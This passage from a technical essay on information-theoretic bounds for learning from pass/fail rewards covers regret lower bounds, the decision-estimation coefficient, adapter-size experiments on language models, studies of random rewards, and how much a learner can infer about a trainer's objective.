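A different argument gives a bound that does grow without limit as the permitted error shrinks, and that is sharper when two possibilities are hard to tell apart. It is called a change of measure because it compares how probable the same training record is in two possible worlds. Lai and Robbins used it in the 1980s to bound regret, and Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier later developed it for finding the best action.

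Suppose an action passes either 50% or 51% of the time, and the learner must decide which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. The learner may stop after any episode.

1. In the 50% world, the relative entropy between the two distributions of a single verdict is 0.00020 nats. For the whole record, the relative entropy is this amount times the expected number of episodes.
2. The learner bases its conclusion on the record, so by a form of the data-processing inequality its conclusions cannot differ between the worlds by more than the records do. It concludes "51%" at most 5% of the time in one world and at least 95% of the time in the other. The relative entropy between those two frequencies is 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65 nats.
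3. The expected number of episodes is therefore at least 2.65/0.00020, or about 13,000.

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only about 9,900 episodes for the same problem. The larger bound, about 13,000, is nearly exact, because a learner that stops as soon as the record favours one world by 19 to 1 needs about that many episodes on average. A learner that had to fix the number in advance would need about 27,000.

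The relative entropy explains why small gaps require many episodes. For pass/fail rewards, Scarlett and Cevher's inequalities place it between 2 × gap² and (2/η) × gap², where η is the probability of the less likely verdict in the second world. As long as neither verdict is rare, the number of episodes needed therefore grows as one over the squared gap.

| Pass rates to tell apart | Relative entropy of one verdict | Average episodes needed |
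|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.020 nats | 130 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.00020 nats | 13,000 |
| 0.50 and 0.501 | 0.0000020 nats | 1.3 million |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.0039 nats | 680 |

The last row has the same gap as the second but needs about a twentieth of the episodes, because a failure rate that doubles from 1% to 2% is easier to notice than one that changes from 49% to 50%.

Demanding more certainty costs much less than detecting a smaller gap. Reducing the error from 5% to 1% raises the 13,000 to about 23,000.

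With more actions, the argument applies to each one separately. Suppose one of ten actions passes 51% of the time and the other nine pass 50% of the time. If the learner must find the best action with 95% reliability whatever the ten pass rates are, it has to test every action about 13,000 times, or about 130,000 episodes in total, because any action it tested too few times might be slightly better than the rest.

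#### The gap that costs the most

Small gaps take many episodes to detect, but each wrong choice loses little reward. If detection takes about 1/gap² episodes and each one loses an average reward equal to the gap, the total loss is about 1/gap. Lai and Robbins proved a long-run version of this for learners that do well on every problem. With pass rates of 0.50 and 0.51, such a learner eventually loses at least about 115 passes for every tenfold increase in the number of episodes. With 0.50 and 0.60, it loses at least about 11.

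In a run of fixed length, a learner loses the most when the gap between two actions is just too small to detect. Over 10,000 episodes, choosing between them at random loses 50 passes if the gap is 0.01 and only 5 if it is 0.001. If the gap is 0.1, random choice would lose 500, but a careful learner avoids most of that loss by finding the better action after a few hundred episodes. The worst gap over T episodes is therefore around 1/√T, and the loss at that gap grows like √T. The regret theorem's √T comes from such cases, so it can be far above the loss on an easy problem.

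### Regret in terms of bits

Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, combine this balance with Fano's inequality. They choose K decisions whose expected rewards differ by at least ε. If the learner doesn't know which is best, it loses at least ε/2 on average whenever it picks wrongly, which gives

Bayesian regret ≥ (εT/2) × [1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K],

where I is the number of bits that the whole run reveals about which decision is best. For example, a learner with 1,024 decisions, a gap of 0.1 and only 4 bits after 10,000 episodes has lost at least 250.

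A larger ε increases the reward lost to each mistake, but it also increases the information in the rewards, which grows like ε²T. The best choice of ε reproduces several known lower bounds, including √(KT) for ordinary bandits. For linear rewards with d features, the method gives √(dT), although the true rate is d√T.

Shufaro and colleagues then ask what happens when a learner can accumulate at most R bits about the best action. Leaving out constants, their two bounds for K unrelated actions are

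- at least √(KT × log K / R) for the worst prior
- at most log K × √(KT / R) for Thompson sampling.

On this account, a quarter of the information means twice the regret. The bounds differ by a factor of √(log K), which is about 3 for K = 1,024 actions with base-2 logarithms. Shufaro and colleagues list closing this gap as future work.

However, the upper bound can't be right as stated. Suppose the warehouse robot's accurate sensor breaks after three episodes. By then the robot has gained 1.55 of its 3 bits on average, and it loses half a parcel per episode from then on. Over 1,000 episodes it loses about 500 parcels, but the formula in the proof gives a maximum of 152. The proof uses R, the total information for the run, where it needs the information from a single episode. Regret can grow as slowly as √T only if the learner eventually gets enough information to find a nearly optimal action,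 and a fixed total below log K can be too little.

The lower bound still holds in this example, because a loss proportional to T exceeds one proportional to √T over a long run. Shufaro and colleagues also give a lower bound that depends on the prior, √(KT × H(A*) / log K), for learners that gather some minimum amount of information. This bound can't apply to every problem with a given entropy, though, since a robot with a working sensor loses only 3.5 parcels however long it runs.

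#### Simulated bandits

The first experiment used eight actions, seven that passed 45% of the time and one that passed 55% of the time. Over 200 runs of each of three algorithms, the algorithms that gained information faster had less regret. But Shufaro and colleagues estimated information from how far an algorithm's action probabilities had moved from the prior, so an algorithm that settled confidently on the wrong action would also score highly. The result is therefore weak evidence that information caused the lower regret.

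#### Choosing between two language models

The second experiment was about when a small language model should hand a question to a larger one. The questions came from MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on many subjects. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, and using the large model subtracted 0.1. Shufaro and colleagues drew ten sets of 200 questions and compared two ways of choosing which questions to hand over. One used the small model's probabilities for the four answers to estimate how much information there was to gain, and the other chose at random. Both used the large model equally often.

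The table gives the average regret over 200 questions when the large model was Mixtral 8x7B.

| Small model | Half handed over, by bits | Half handed over, at random | 70% handed over, by bits | 70% handed over, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38.7 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 38 | 44.5 | 32 | 35.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 35.0 | 44.0 | 27.0 | 34.0 |

Choosing by bits did better in every case. Shufaro and colleagues say the advantage grows as the large model is used more, but these results show that only for Mistral. For Gemma, the advantage falls from 6.5 at 50% to 3.6 at 70% and about 1 at 90%. It has to disappear by 100%, when both methods send every question to the large model.

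Always using Mixtral gave a regret of 22 in the comparison with Gemma and 18.2 in the comparison with Mistral, both lower than any mixture tested. At a cost of 0.1 per question, there was therefore no reason to use the small model. The experiment supports choosing by bits when something other than this cost limits access to the large model.

As described, the method would hand over the questions on which the small model is most confident. It measures information by the relative entropy between the small model's probabilities and a uniform guess, and hands over questions where this value is high. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits minus the relative entropy, so the experiment presumably handed over questions where the value was low. Either way, the experiment tests a sensible way of using a model's uncertainty, and its result does not depend on the regret bounds.

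### The decision-estimation coefficient

The information ratio gives upper bounds on regret but not lower ones. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), Dylan Foster and colleagues proposed a measure of difficulty that gives both, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). The DEC requires only a list of models that might be true, with no prior over them. Each model gives the distribution of what the learner would observe after any action.

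The coefficient is the value of a game. The learner has a reference model, which is its current estimate, and picks action probabilities. An opponent then picks the true model from the list to make the following as large as possible:

expected regret − γ × expected squared distance between the true and reference models.

The learner tries to minimize it. The Hellinger distance measures how much the two models differ in their predictions of what the learner will observe. When the models are close together, its square behaves much like relative entropy. γ sets how much reward a surprising observation counts as.

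If the value is small, the learner can always choose actions that either lose little reward or reveal an error in its estimate. If it is large, some model is hard to distinguish from the reference even though being wrong about it loses a lot of reward, and no learner can avoid that loss.

#### Its relation to the information ratio

The DEC subtracts information from regret, whereas the information ratio divides squared regret by information. A limit on the ratio implies a limit on the difference. If the squared regret is at most Γ times the information I, then

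regret − γI ≤ √(ΓI) − γI ≤ Γ/(4γ),

because the middle expression is largest when √I = √Γ/(2γ). With K unrelated actions, Γ is at most K/2 and the difference is at most K/(8γ). The DEC for the same problem is also at most a constant times K/γ.

In *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022) made this resemblance an equivalence by defining a version of the information ratio that uses the difference and takes the worst prior. They proved that this version equals the DEC, up to a factor of at most 4 in γ, when the list of models includes every mixture of them. A mixture corresponds to an environment that draws a new model at random in each episode.

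Including mixtures changes nothing for ordinary bandits. An action that passes 40% of the time on half the days, chosen at random, and 60% on the rest is equivalent to an action that passes 50% of the time. Mixtures matter for MDPs because a learner can use repeated visits to learn a fixed maze, but not one that changes before every visit. With S states, A actions and H steps, the DEC for a fixed MDP grows only polynomially in S, A and H. With mixtures it grows at least like A to the power of S or H, whichever is smaller. For the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, that is 4⁵ = 1,024.

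Foster and colleagues show that their version of the ratio is the same whether or not the list includes the mixtures, so it can't distinguish the fixed maze from the changing one and may greatly overstate the difficulty of the fixed one. This is consistent with the polynomial limit that Hao and Lattimore found for MDPs, because they counted information about the whole environment, which stays fixed during the run, while Foster and colleagues' version counts only information about the best policy.

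#### Where each gives tight or loose answers

For K unrelated actions, the DEC gives an upper bound that grows like √(KT log K) and a lower bound that grows like √(KT). Ignoring constants, the upper bound is about 1.5 times the lower bound for ten actions.

The DEC can be much too low when the learner has to choose among many possibilities at once. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) refined the measure but left a gap between the upper and lower bounds. According to *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024), the upper bound on the number of episodes needed to bring the loss per episode down to ε is larger than the lower bound by a factor of up to the logarithm of the number of models.

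For linear rewards with d features, the number of episodes actually needed grows like d²/ε², while the DEC's lower bound grows like d/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 episodes against 2,000, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the proof technique. The DEC's lower bound compares the reference with one alternative at a time, as in the example with 50% and 51%. It therefore accounts for the episodes needed to explore, but not for those needed to pick one answer out of many, which Fano's inequality includes through log n.

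They add the missing quantity, a "fractional covering number" N, which is roughly how many blind guesses the learner would need to hit a nearly optimal policy if it spread its guesses as well as possible. The number of episodes any learner needs grows at least like log N, and some learner succeeds with a number that grows polynomially in N. For 1,024 unrelated policies, N is 1,024 and its natural logarithm is about 7, so the gap between these bounds is wide. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since the search among 1,024 components took 10 episodes when the learner could test groups and about 512 when it tested one at a time.

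Combining N with the DEC narrows the range when the list of models includes all their mixtures. The upper bound is then at most about the square of the lower bound, so if the lower bound is 1,000 episodes, the upper bound could still be a million.

The information ratio has an advantage over the DEC when the learner has useful prior knowledge, because that knowledge lowers the regret theorem's limit. The DEC takes the worst case over the list of models, so it reflects that knowledge only if someone shortens the list.

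Recent research has mostly extended these tools to new settings:

- *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) uses the DEC to bound the loss that a learner must exceed with a stated probability.
- *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) bounds the average loss in the worst share of runs, which matters to a trainer who fears a few very bad ones.
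- *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) adapts the DEC to learners that estimate rewards by fitting all their past data. Its version adds the estimated reward a learner gives up to a penalty for collecting data that poorly cover the alternatives.

### Judging a claimed bound

Anyone relying on a claimed number of episodes can compare it with the best bound in the other direction, provided both describe the same problem. Confirming that they do takes three checks, and the example with 1,024 policies and flipped answers shows how much each check matters.

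1. **Same target.** Finding the exact policy takes at least 17 episodes, but finding the right group of 16 near-copies may take as few as 9. A bound on regret is a different target again, because a learner can have low regret without identifying anything.
2. **Same prior.** The 17 episodes assume that all the policies are equally likely. A learner that starts 90% sure of one policy can name it at once with 10% error. A lower bound for the worst prior likewise shows nothing about a learner whose prior is much better.
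3. **Same feedback.** The 17 episodes also assume that the learner may ask any yes/no question. If it can test only one policy per episode, it needs 921 tests for 10% error even when every answer is accurate. Fano's inequality with accurate answers gives only 9, which is true but useless for this learner.
4. **A lower and an upper bound that come close.** To get an upper bound, one can describe a learner and calculate how it does. Suppose it halves the candidates ten times, repeating each question until one answer leads by two, or by three for two of the ten questions. It then names the wrong policy 9.6% of the time and takes 27 episodes on average. Fano's inequality gives 16.1 as the minimum average, so the best possible learner needs between 16.1 and 27.

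The fourth step often fails for published bounds because they leave out constants. Two bounds that both grow like √T can still differ by a factor of a thousand, and then neither gives a usable number of episodes. Sometimes the upper bound is below the lower one, as it was for the robot with the broken sensor. If both bounds describe the same problem, at least one must be wrong.

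## Compare the count with real language-model training

Researchers can restrict how much a language model's training run can store, then see whether the model does any worse. This test is indirect because nobody can tell from a model's weights how many bits it has learned from its rewards.

### Adapter size as a measure

Reward training normally changes every weight in the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. The smallest adapter for it, called rank-1, multiplies a column of 4,096 trained numbers by a row of 4,096 trained numbers and adds the product to the matrix, so training changes only 8,192 numbers.

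If the adapter takes up b bits, then

I(θ; trained model | base model) ≤ H(adapter) ≤ b,

where the base model is the model before reward training. Anyone who has the base model needs only the adapter to reconstruct the trained one, and b bits can specify at most 2ᵇ different adapters. This limit holds for any training method, including gradient training, which the regret theorems do not cover.

If a b-bit adapter performs as well as a fully trained model, then b bits are enough to improve the base model that much. The adapter's size doesn't show how many of those bits came from the rewards, because an adapter also records chance events in training, such as which attempts the model happened to make. Full training may also have stored more than b bits.

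### A rank-1 adapter and 320,000 rewards

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines used this method in 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt gives one pass/fail reward, the whole run provides at most about 320,000 bits. Training a rank-1 adapter, which has about 3 million numbers for this model, reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights.

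They chose Llama because Qwen's developers had included pre-training data that improves mathematical ability, which makes it harder to tell what a Qwen model learns from rewards.

The same adapters did run out of capacity when trained on text. On two large sets of written answers, the smaller adapters matched full training at first and then fell behind, and the smaller the adapter, the sooner this happened. This shows that the method can detect a shortage of capacity. Thinking Machines cites earlier experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, so an adapter with 3 million parameters might hold 6 million bits. Memorising text typically takes about 1 bit per token, so the adapter would be full after about 6 million tokens.

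At one bit per reward, filling the same 6 million bits would take 19 times as many rewards as the run provided. The result is therefore consistent with the ceiling of one bit per reward, but it would also be consistent with ten bits per reward. A sharper test needs an adapter that holds fewer bits than the run's rewards could supply under the ceiling.

Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines also predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result of a much larger run, DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. That run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which makes 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits. Their own largest experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 100,000 harder problems. The model improved almost identically with adapters of different sizes and with full training, both on the training problems and on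 two recent years of a mathematics competition.

### Thirteen numbers and 90,000 rewards

Morris and colleagues made the adapter far smaller than the ceiling. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix by remixing its two strongest existing directions instead of learning new ones. Fixed random matrices turn a few trained numbers into the new mixture. Many layers share these numbers, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single trained number.

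The adapter has 13 numbers of 16 bits each, which take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues trained it on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 arithmetic word problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the set, for a total of about 90,000 pass/fail rewards. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters then solved 91% of the test problems with this adapter and 95% with one of 120 numbers.

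The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could store at most 208 bits, or one for every 433 rewards. Most of the rewards would add little to what a learner already had from earlier ones. By the rule of half a bit per parameter for each doubling of the number of episodes, 90,000 episodes would give a learner roughly 107 bits of information about 13 smooth parameters, ignoring the constant.

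Training on worked solutions did much worse with adapters this small. The model scored 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it needed at least a million to do its best. Morris and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant details in the solutions, which a tiny adapter has no room for. They also note a possible confound, since the model did not write the solutions itself. Learning to imitate someone else's style may work differently from reinforcing one's own.

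#### Two baselines

How much the model improved depends on which starting score is right. The paper's text gives 76% for the untrained model, while a table gives 88.2%. The table's caption attributes its baselines to an earlier paper by another group, but Morris and colleagues do not explain the difference. The table also gives 76.0% for a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, so the two models may have been mixed up. Alternatively, the two evaluations may have used different prompts or scoring.

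The 13 numbers raised the score by 15 points if the baseline is 76%, but by less than three if it is 88.2%. Measured against the higher baseline, both supervised runs made the model worse. The comparison between rewards and worked solutions holds with either baseline, but the claim that 26 bytes taught the model a lot of arithmetic does not hold with the higher one.

The harder benchmarks give better evidence. After training on 8,523 difficult problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.1% over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, when 13 numbers were trained and 53.2% when 196 were. The untrained model averaged 40.3% and full training reached 55.2%, so training 196 numbers gave 87% of the gain from full training. The scores for the untrained model and full training come from the other group's paper, so small differences in evaluation could affect this comparison too.

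#### A guarantee from a short description

A small adapter can also limit how far a model's accuracy on its training problems exceeds its accuracy on new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a limit that depends on the adapter's size in bits, C, and the number of training problems, m. With many sampled answers per problem and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about

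√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / (2m)].

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the bound on the difference in accuracy is 0.10, or ten percentage points. For 3 million 16-bit numbers, it is 47, which is useless because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

Intuitively, a 208-bit adapter has too little room to memorise the answers to 7,500 problems. But the guarantee assumes that the base model was fixed independently of those problems. If they were in the pre-training data, the base model's weights could already contain the answers, and the adapter would only have to get the model to output them.

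### The base model supplies most of the skill

Suppose the warehouse robot has 1,024 complete driving programs in memory, each a million bits long. A trainer can select the right one with 10 bits, whereas a robot with no programs would need closer to a million bits. The number of bits needed therefore measures how far the base model is from the desired behaviour, not how difficult the behaviour is.

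This seems to be much of what happens in mathematics training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, in four pairs of models, adapters with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters could match models trained with rewards. It attributes this result to reasoning patterns that the base models already had.

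The size of adapter needed depends heavily on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five. The task and the reward rule were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training, although the two families' architectures also differ.

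Rewards can do very little when the base model lacks the necessary knowledge. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark of 1,877 artificial hardware and training failures for a model to diagnose. In a pilot, 15 steps of reward training raised the base model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Training on 1,200 correct diagnoses instead raised it to 0.785 on the hard problems.

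The pilot ran for only 15 steps, so it doesn't show that the task can't be learned from rewards. A 60-step run produced no detectable improvement on familiar kinds of problem and a gain of about a third of a point on unfamiliar ones. Sagtani and Garg found that the mistakes left after supervised training were mostly the same in every attempt, which probably gave GRPO few differences between attempts to learn from.

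### Scores can rise when rewards are random

A more serious difficulty for the adapter experiments is that some models improve even when the rewards contain no information about the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did.

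Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness. If a coin toss decides each reward, then

I(reward; correctness | question, history) = 0.

The proof compares two hypothetical training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Because training never uses the key, both runs make the same attempts and updates. The final models are identical, so neither can have learned anything from its rewards about which key was in use.

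If an adapter were trained on random rewards, its parameters would still change, and the model's score might still rise. So neither result proves that the model learned anything from the rewards. Morris and colleagues used correct-answer rewards in all their reward-training runs, so they have no random-reward run to compare with the 13 parameters they trained.

#### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Under uninformative rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

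*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) instead attributes the effect to leaked test problems. When shown the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On newly made arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, correct rewards gave steady improvement and random ones did not. With correct rewards, the Qwen model also beat its original best-of-16 score. This is good evidence that correct rewards can teach a model something that random ones cannot.

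Leaked problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on artificial problems. They studied OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies from many stages of training. A copy from near the end of pre-training started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random rewards. A slightly later copy started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

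In the later result, four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation and finds that random-reward updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It also argues that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. To test whether this fully explains the difference between models, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later copy of OLMo-2 on the same attempts with the same random rewards. On attempts written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy gained 0.6. On attempts written by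 the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. The gains therefore depend on the model being trained as well as on the quality of the attempts.

The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Under random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction leads the model to write in a way that the random updates can happen to strengthen, even though it contains no answers.

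*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also found, in a simplified setting, that the effect of uninformative rewards depends on the prompts. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

#### Better controls

Some of the reported gains may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reward training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the untrained one when evaluated properly. A model can lose points by putting its answer in the wrong format or reaching the output length limit. Training may mainly fix these problems, which better prompts and settings could also fix without changing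 the model's weights.

A random-reward run is a useful control because it has the same prompts, updates and number of episodes as the real run. For the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training, correct rewards did 75 points better than random ones, which is strong evidence that the model used the information in the correct rewards. But the 75 points can't be converted into bits, because a single bit may change one answer or thousands.

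Experimenters can also easily put information back into the control by accident. In the experiment with identical attempts, the later copy of OLMo-2 reached 80% in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. Using the correct answers to choose the best of 16 runs may add up to 4 bits of information about those answers, and the chosen model is then no longer the product of random rewards alone. The average gain is therefore the fairer measure.

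A model's initial pass rate is a poor guide to how much it will improve. Two copies of OLMo-2 each initially solved 3.5% of the artificial problems, so the first rewards could carry at most 0.22 bits each. After the same training with correct rewards, one copy's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

The July 2026 essay that credits Ord and Patel with the ceilings on rewards also tries to explain why reward training works so fast. Models often go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes improve noticeably in ten. The essay's explanation, described earlier, is that rewards provide few bits, but all of them are about the task.

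The essay describes this as a difference in signal-to-noise ratio. In pre-training, the updates that would help with a particular task are mixed with far more that help predict unrelated words. The model settles at a level of detail where the useful updates no longer stand out. When developers lower the learning rate, each update becomes smaller, so random errors average out better and the model's predictions suddenly improve. According to the essay, reward training produces the same kind of jump, but for one task instead of for text in general.

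The argument also explains why rewards work badly for an untrained model. A few bits are enough if the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, but not to learn a language from nothing. Older systems that learned video games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play. Language-model developers now often add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and reward training, in which the model trains on text that resembles the tasks ahead. According to the essay, this stage is meant to raise the pass rate, so that each reward carries more information, and to reduce the number of bits the model still needs.

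The speed is less puzzling if one counts episodes instead of steps. With as many episodes per step as DeepSeek used, ten steps contain 5,120 episodes. Their rewards could carry up to 5,120 bits, about 25 times what the 13-number adapter can hold.

One piece of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reward training, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. But, as explained earlier, tokens the model wrote itself add no information beyond which attempts passed. A learner that sees only the successes also cannot learn from the failures. Counting information therefore gives no reason to expect imitation to work better, so its worse results do not show that irrelevant bits were the problem.

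Rewards are also noisy, because a pass reinforces even the tokens that had nothing to do with the success. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on only the minority of tokens where the model was most uncertain worked better than training on all of them. This suggests that parts of the full update were not useful.

The 13-number experiment fits the essay's account, because solutions contain many details that a tiny adapter cannot store. Sagtani and Garg's pilot shows the limit of that account. The model learned far more from their 1,200 correct diagnoses, which were also text but entirely about the task, than from the rewards. The comparison depends on how many relevant bits a model still needs and how many each kind of training supplies. Nobody has measured either number for a real language model, and *High-Dimensional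 Statistics* (2026) lists when a model needs richer feedback than pass/fail rewards as a basic open question.

### Varying the density of rewards

If adapters have to store what rewards teach, a trainer who gives more feedback per episode should eventually need a larger adapter. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, a student report for a Stanford course in 2026, tested this with a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters. The training method was GRPO throughout, and only the rewards changed:

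- a pass or a fail for the final answer
- a score for each step of the reasoning, from a model that judged whether the step looked plausible
- a score for each token, based on how much more or less likely a larger Qwen3 model was to write it.

Gernitis trained adapters of five sizes and the full model three times with each kind of reward, for a total of 54 runs. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

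| Reward | Accuracy with a rank-1 adapter | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55% | 55% |
| Each step, at the best point in training | 47% | 48% |
| Each token | 43% | 42% |

A rank-1 adapter matched full training in every case, and larger adapters brought no clear benefit. Gernitis concludes that the amount of information in the rewards does not determine how large an adapter must be.

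The experiment was probably too small to support that conclusion. Each run had 100 steps of 16 attempts, or 1,600 attempts. By the report's estimate, a rank-1 adapter has 0.01% to 0.1% as many parameters as the model, or 170,000 to 1.7 million here. At 2 bits per parameter, filling the adapter would require each attempt to supply about 200 to 2,000 new bits. A pass/fail reward cannot supply that many, and a few dozen step scores almost certainly cannot. Scores for up to 1,536 tokens might, but many of them would repeat information from earlier scores. The test set also had only 100 problems, so each accuracy has a typical error of about five points.

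A denser reward can supply more bits and still be worse for the trainer if those bits measure something other than correctness. With a score for each step, the model got more reward for writing more steps, so its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Accuracy eventually fell to zero because the model no longer reached a final answer. Training with a score for each token was stable, but it produced lower accuracy than a single pass-or-fail score because it rewarded resemblance to the larger model instead of correctness.

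In other experiments, dense feedback did help. Gernitis cites a report from Thinking Machines that token-by-token feedback from a stronger model made training 50 to 100 times faster than rewards for final answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang tried this kind of feedback with TinyLoRA adapters, which are small enough for storage capacity to matter. They first trained a large adapter with pass/fail rewards, then used the resulting model to teach one with a tiny adapter. On mathematics problems, the tiny adapter earned about 10% more reward than one trained directly with pass/fail rewards for the same number of steps. The tiny adapter therefore had room for a better solution than direct training had found, so the difficulty of finding that solution, rather than a lack of storage capacity, limited direct training.

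## Turn bits about the policy into limits on knowing the trainer's objective

So far we have counted bits about the best policy, or about which attempts passed. To find out how much a learner could have learned about the objective, we have to follow the information from the objective to the trained weights, because each step can lose some of it.

### The chain from objective to weights

The trainer has an objective, θ, and chooses a reward rule, F. The rule turns the learner's attempts into rewards, R, and the training method turns the rewards into trained weights, W:

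θ → F → R → W.

The learner also has a base model, a set of problems and some random numbers. These may already contain information about θ, so we treat them as given and count only what the rewards add. The rewards then depend on the objective only through the rule, and the weights depend on the rule only through the rewards. The data-processing inequality applies at every link, which gives

I(θ; W) ≤ the smallest of I(θ; F), I(F; R) and I(R; W).

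The reward rule can carry very little information about the trainer's objective. If a trainer picks one of 1,024 ready-made test suites, at most 10 bits about the objective can reach the learner, however many episodes follow. Two trainers who want different things but pick the same suite will reward the same attempts. If they also start from the same model with the same random numbers, they will produce identical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights which trainer produced them. The warehouse trainer's two reasons for wanting a parcel on one shelf are an example.

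This link can carry much more information when the rule is a person's judgement, because a rater's verdicts can depend on almost anything the rater cares about. A useful upper bound then has to come from the rewards or the weights.

Storage limits how much information the weights can carry about the rewards. The 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues could hold at most 208 bits. But W has to include everything the learner keeps, such as a DQN's buffer of recent experience or the notes a system writes for itself between episodes.

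The learner can get less information about the objective than any single link allows. Suppose the objective affects only whether the rule rejects answers of more than 1,000 words, which is 1 bit, and the learner never writes such an answer. The rewards may contain thousands of bits about other parts of the rule but none about the length limit.

### A count for a million episodes

For the link from rule to rewards, we can add up the pass/fail ceilings. Suppose a run has a million episodes and the learner's chance of passing rises in three stages.

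| Episodes | Pass rate | Most bits per episode | Most bits in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 8,079 |
| 400,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 400,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.99 | 0.081 | 40,397 |

The total is about 448,000 bits, less than half of the million that one bit per episode would allow. The middle stage accounts for 89% of the total. Calculating from the whole run's average pass rate, 69.6%, would give a looser ceiling of 886,000 bits. If the rule gave the wrong result at random in one episode in ten, the 448,000-bit ceiling would fall to about 227,000.

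This is still enough information to fill a plain-text document of about 9,000 words (56 kilobytes). If all of it were about the trainer, the learner could know the trainer very well.

Most of it may concern the task instead. Take a learner that repairs factory machines and passes if the machine starts. Let M stand for the facts it has to discover, such as which part tends to fail in which model. By the chain rule,

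I(θ, M; R) = I(θ; R) + I(M; R | θ).

The ceiling of 448,000 bits applies to the sum. If the objective affects the rule only through eight yes/no choices, such as whether to fail a repair that uses too many spare parts, then I(θ; R) is at most 8 bits. Any other information the learner gets from the rewards is about machines.

When the task is to satisfy the trainer's taste, a larger share of the information in the rewards is about the trainer. A learner that writes jokes for one person can find out whether a joke is good only from that person's reaction, so nearly every informative reward is about that person. The rewards still overlap in what they reveal, because information about a fixed set of smooth parameters grows only logarithmically with the number of rewards.

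### Rules the learner already knows

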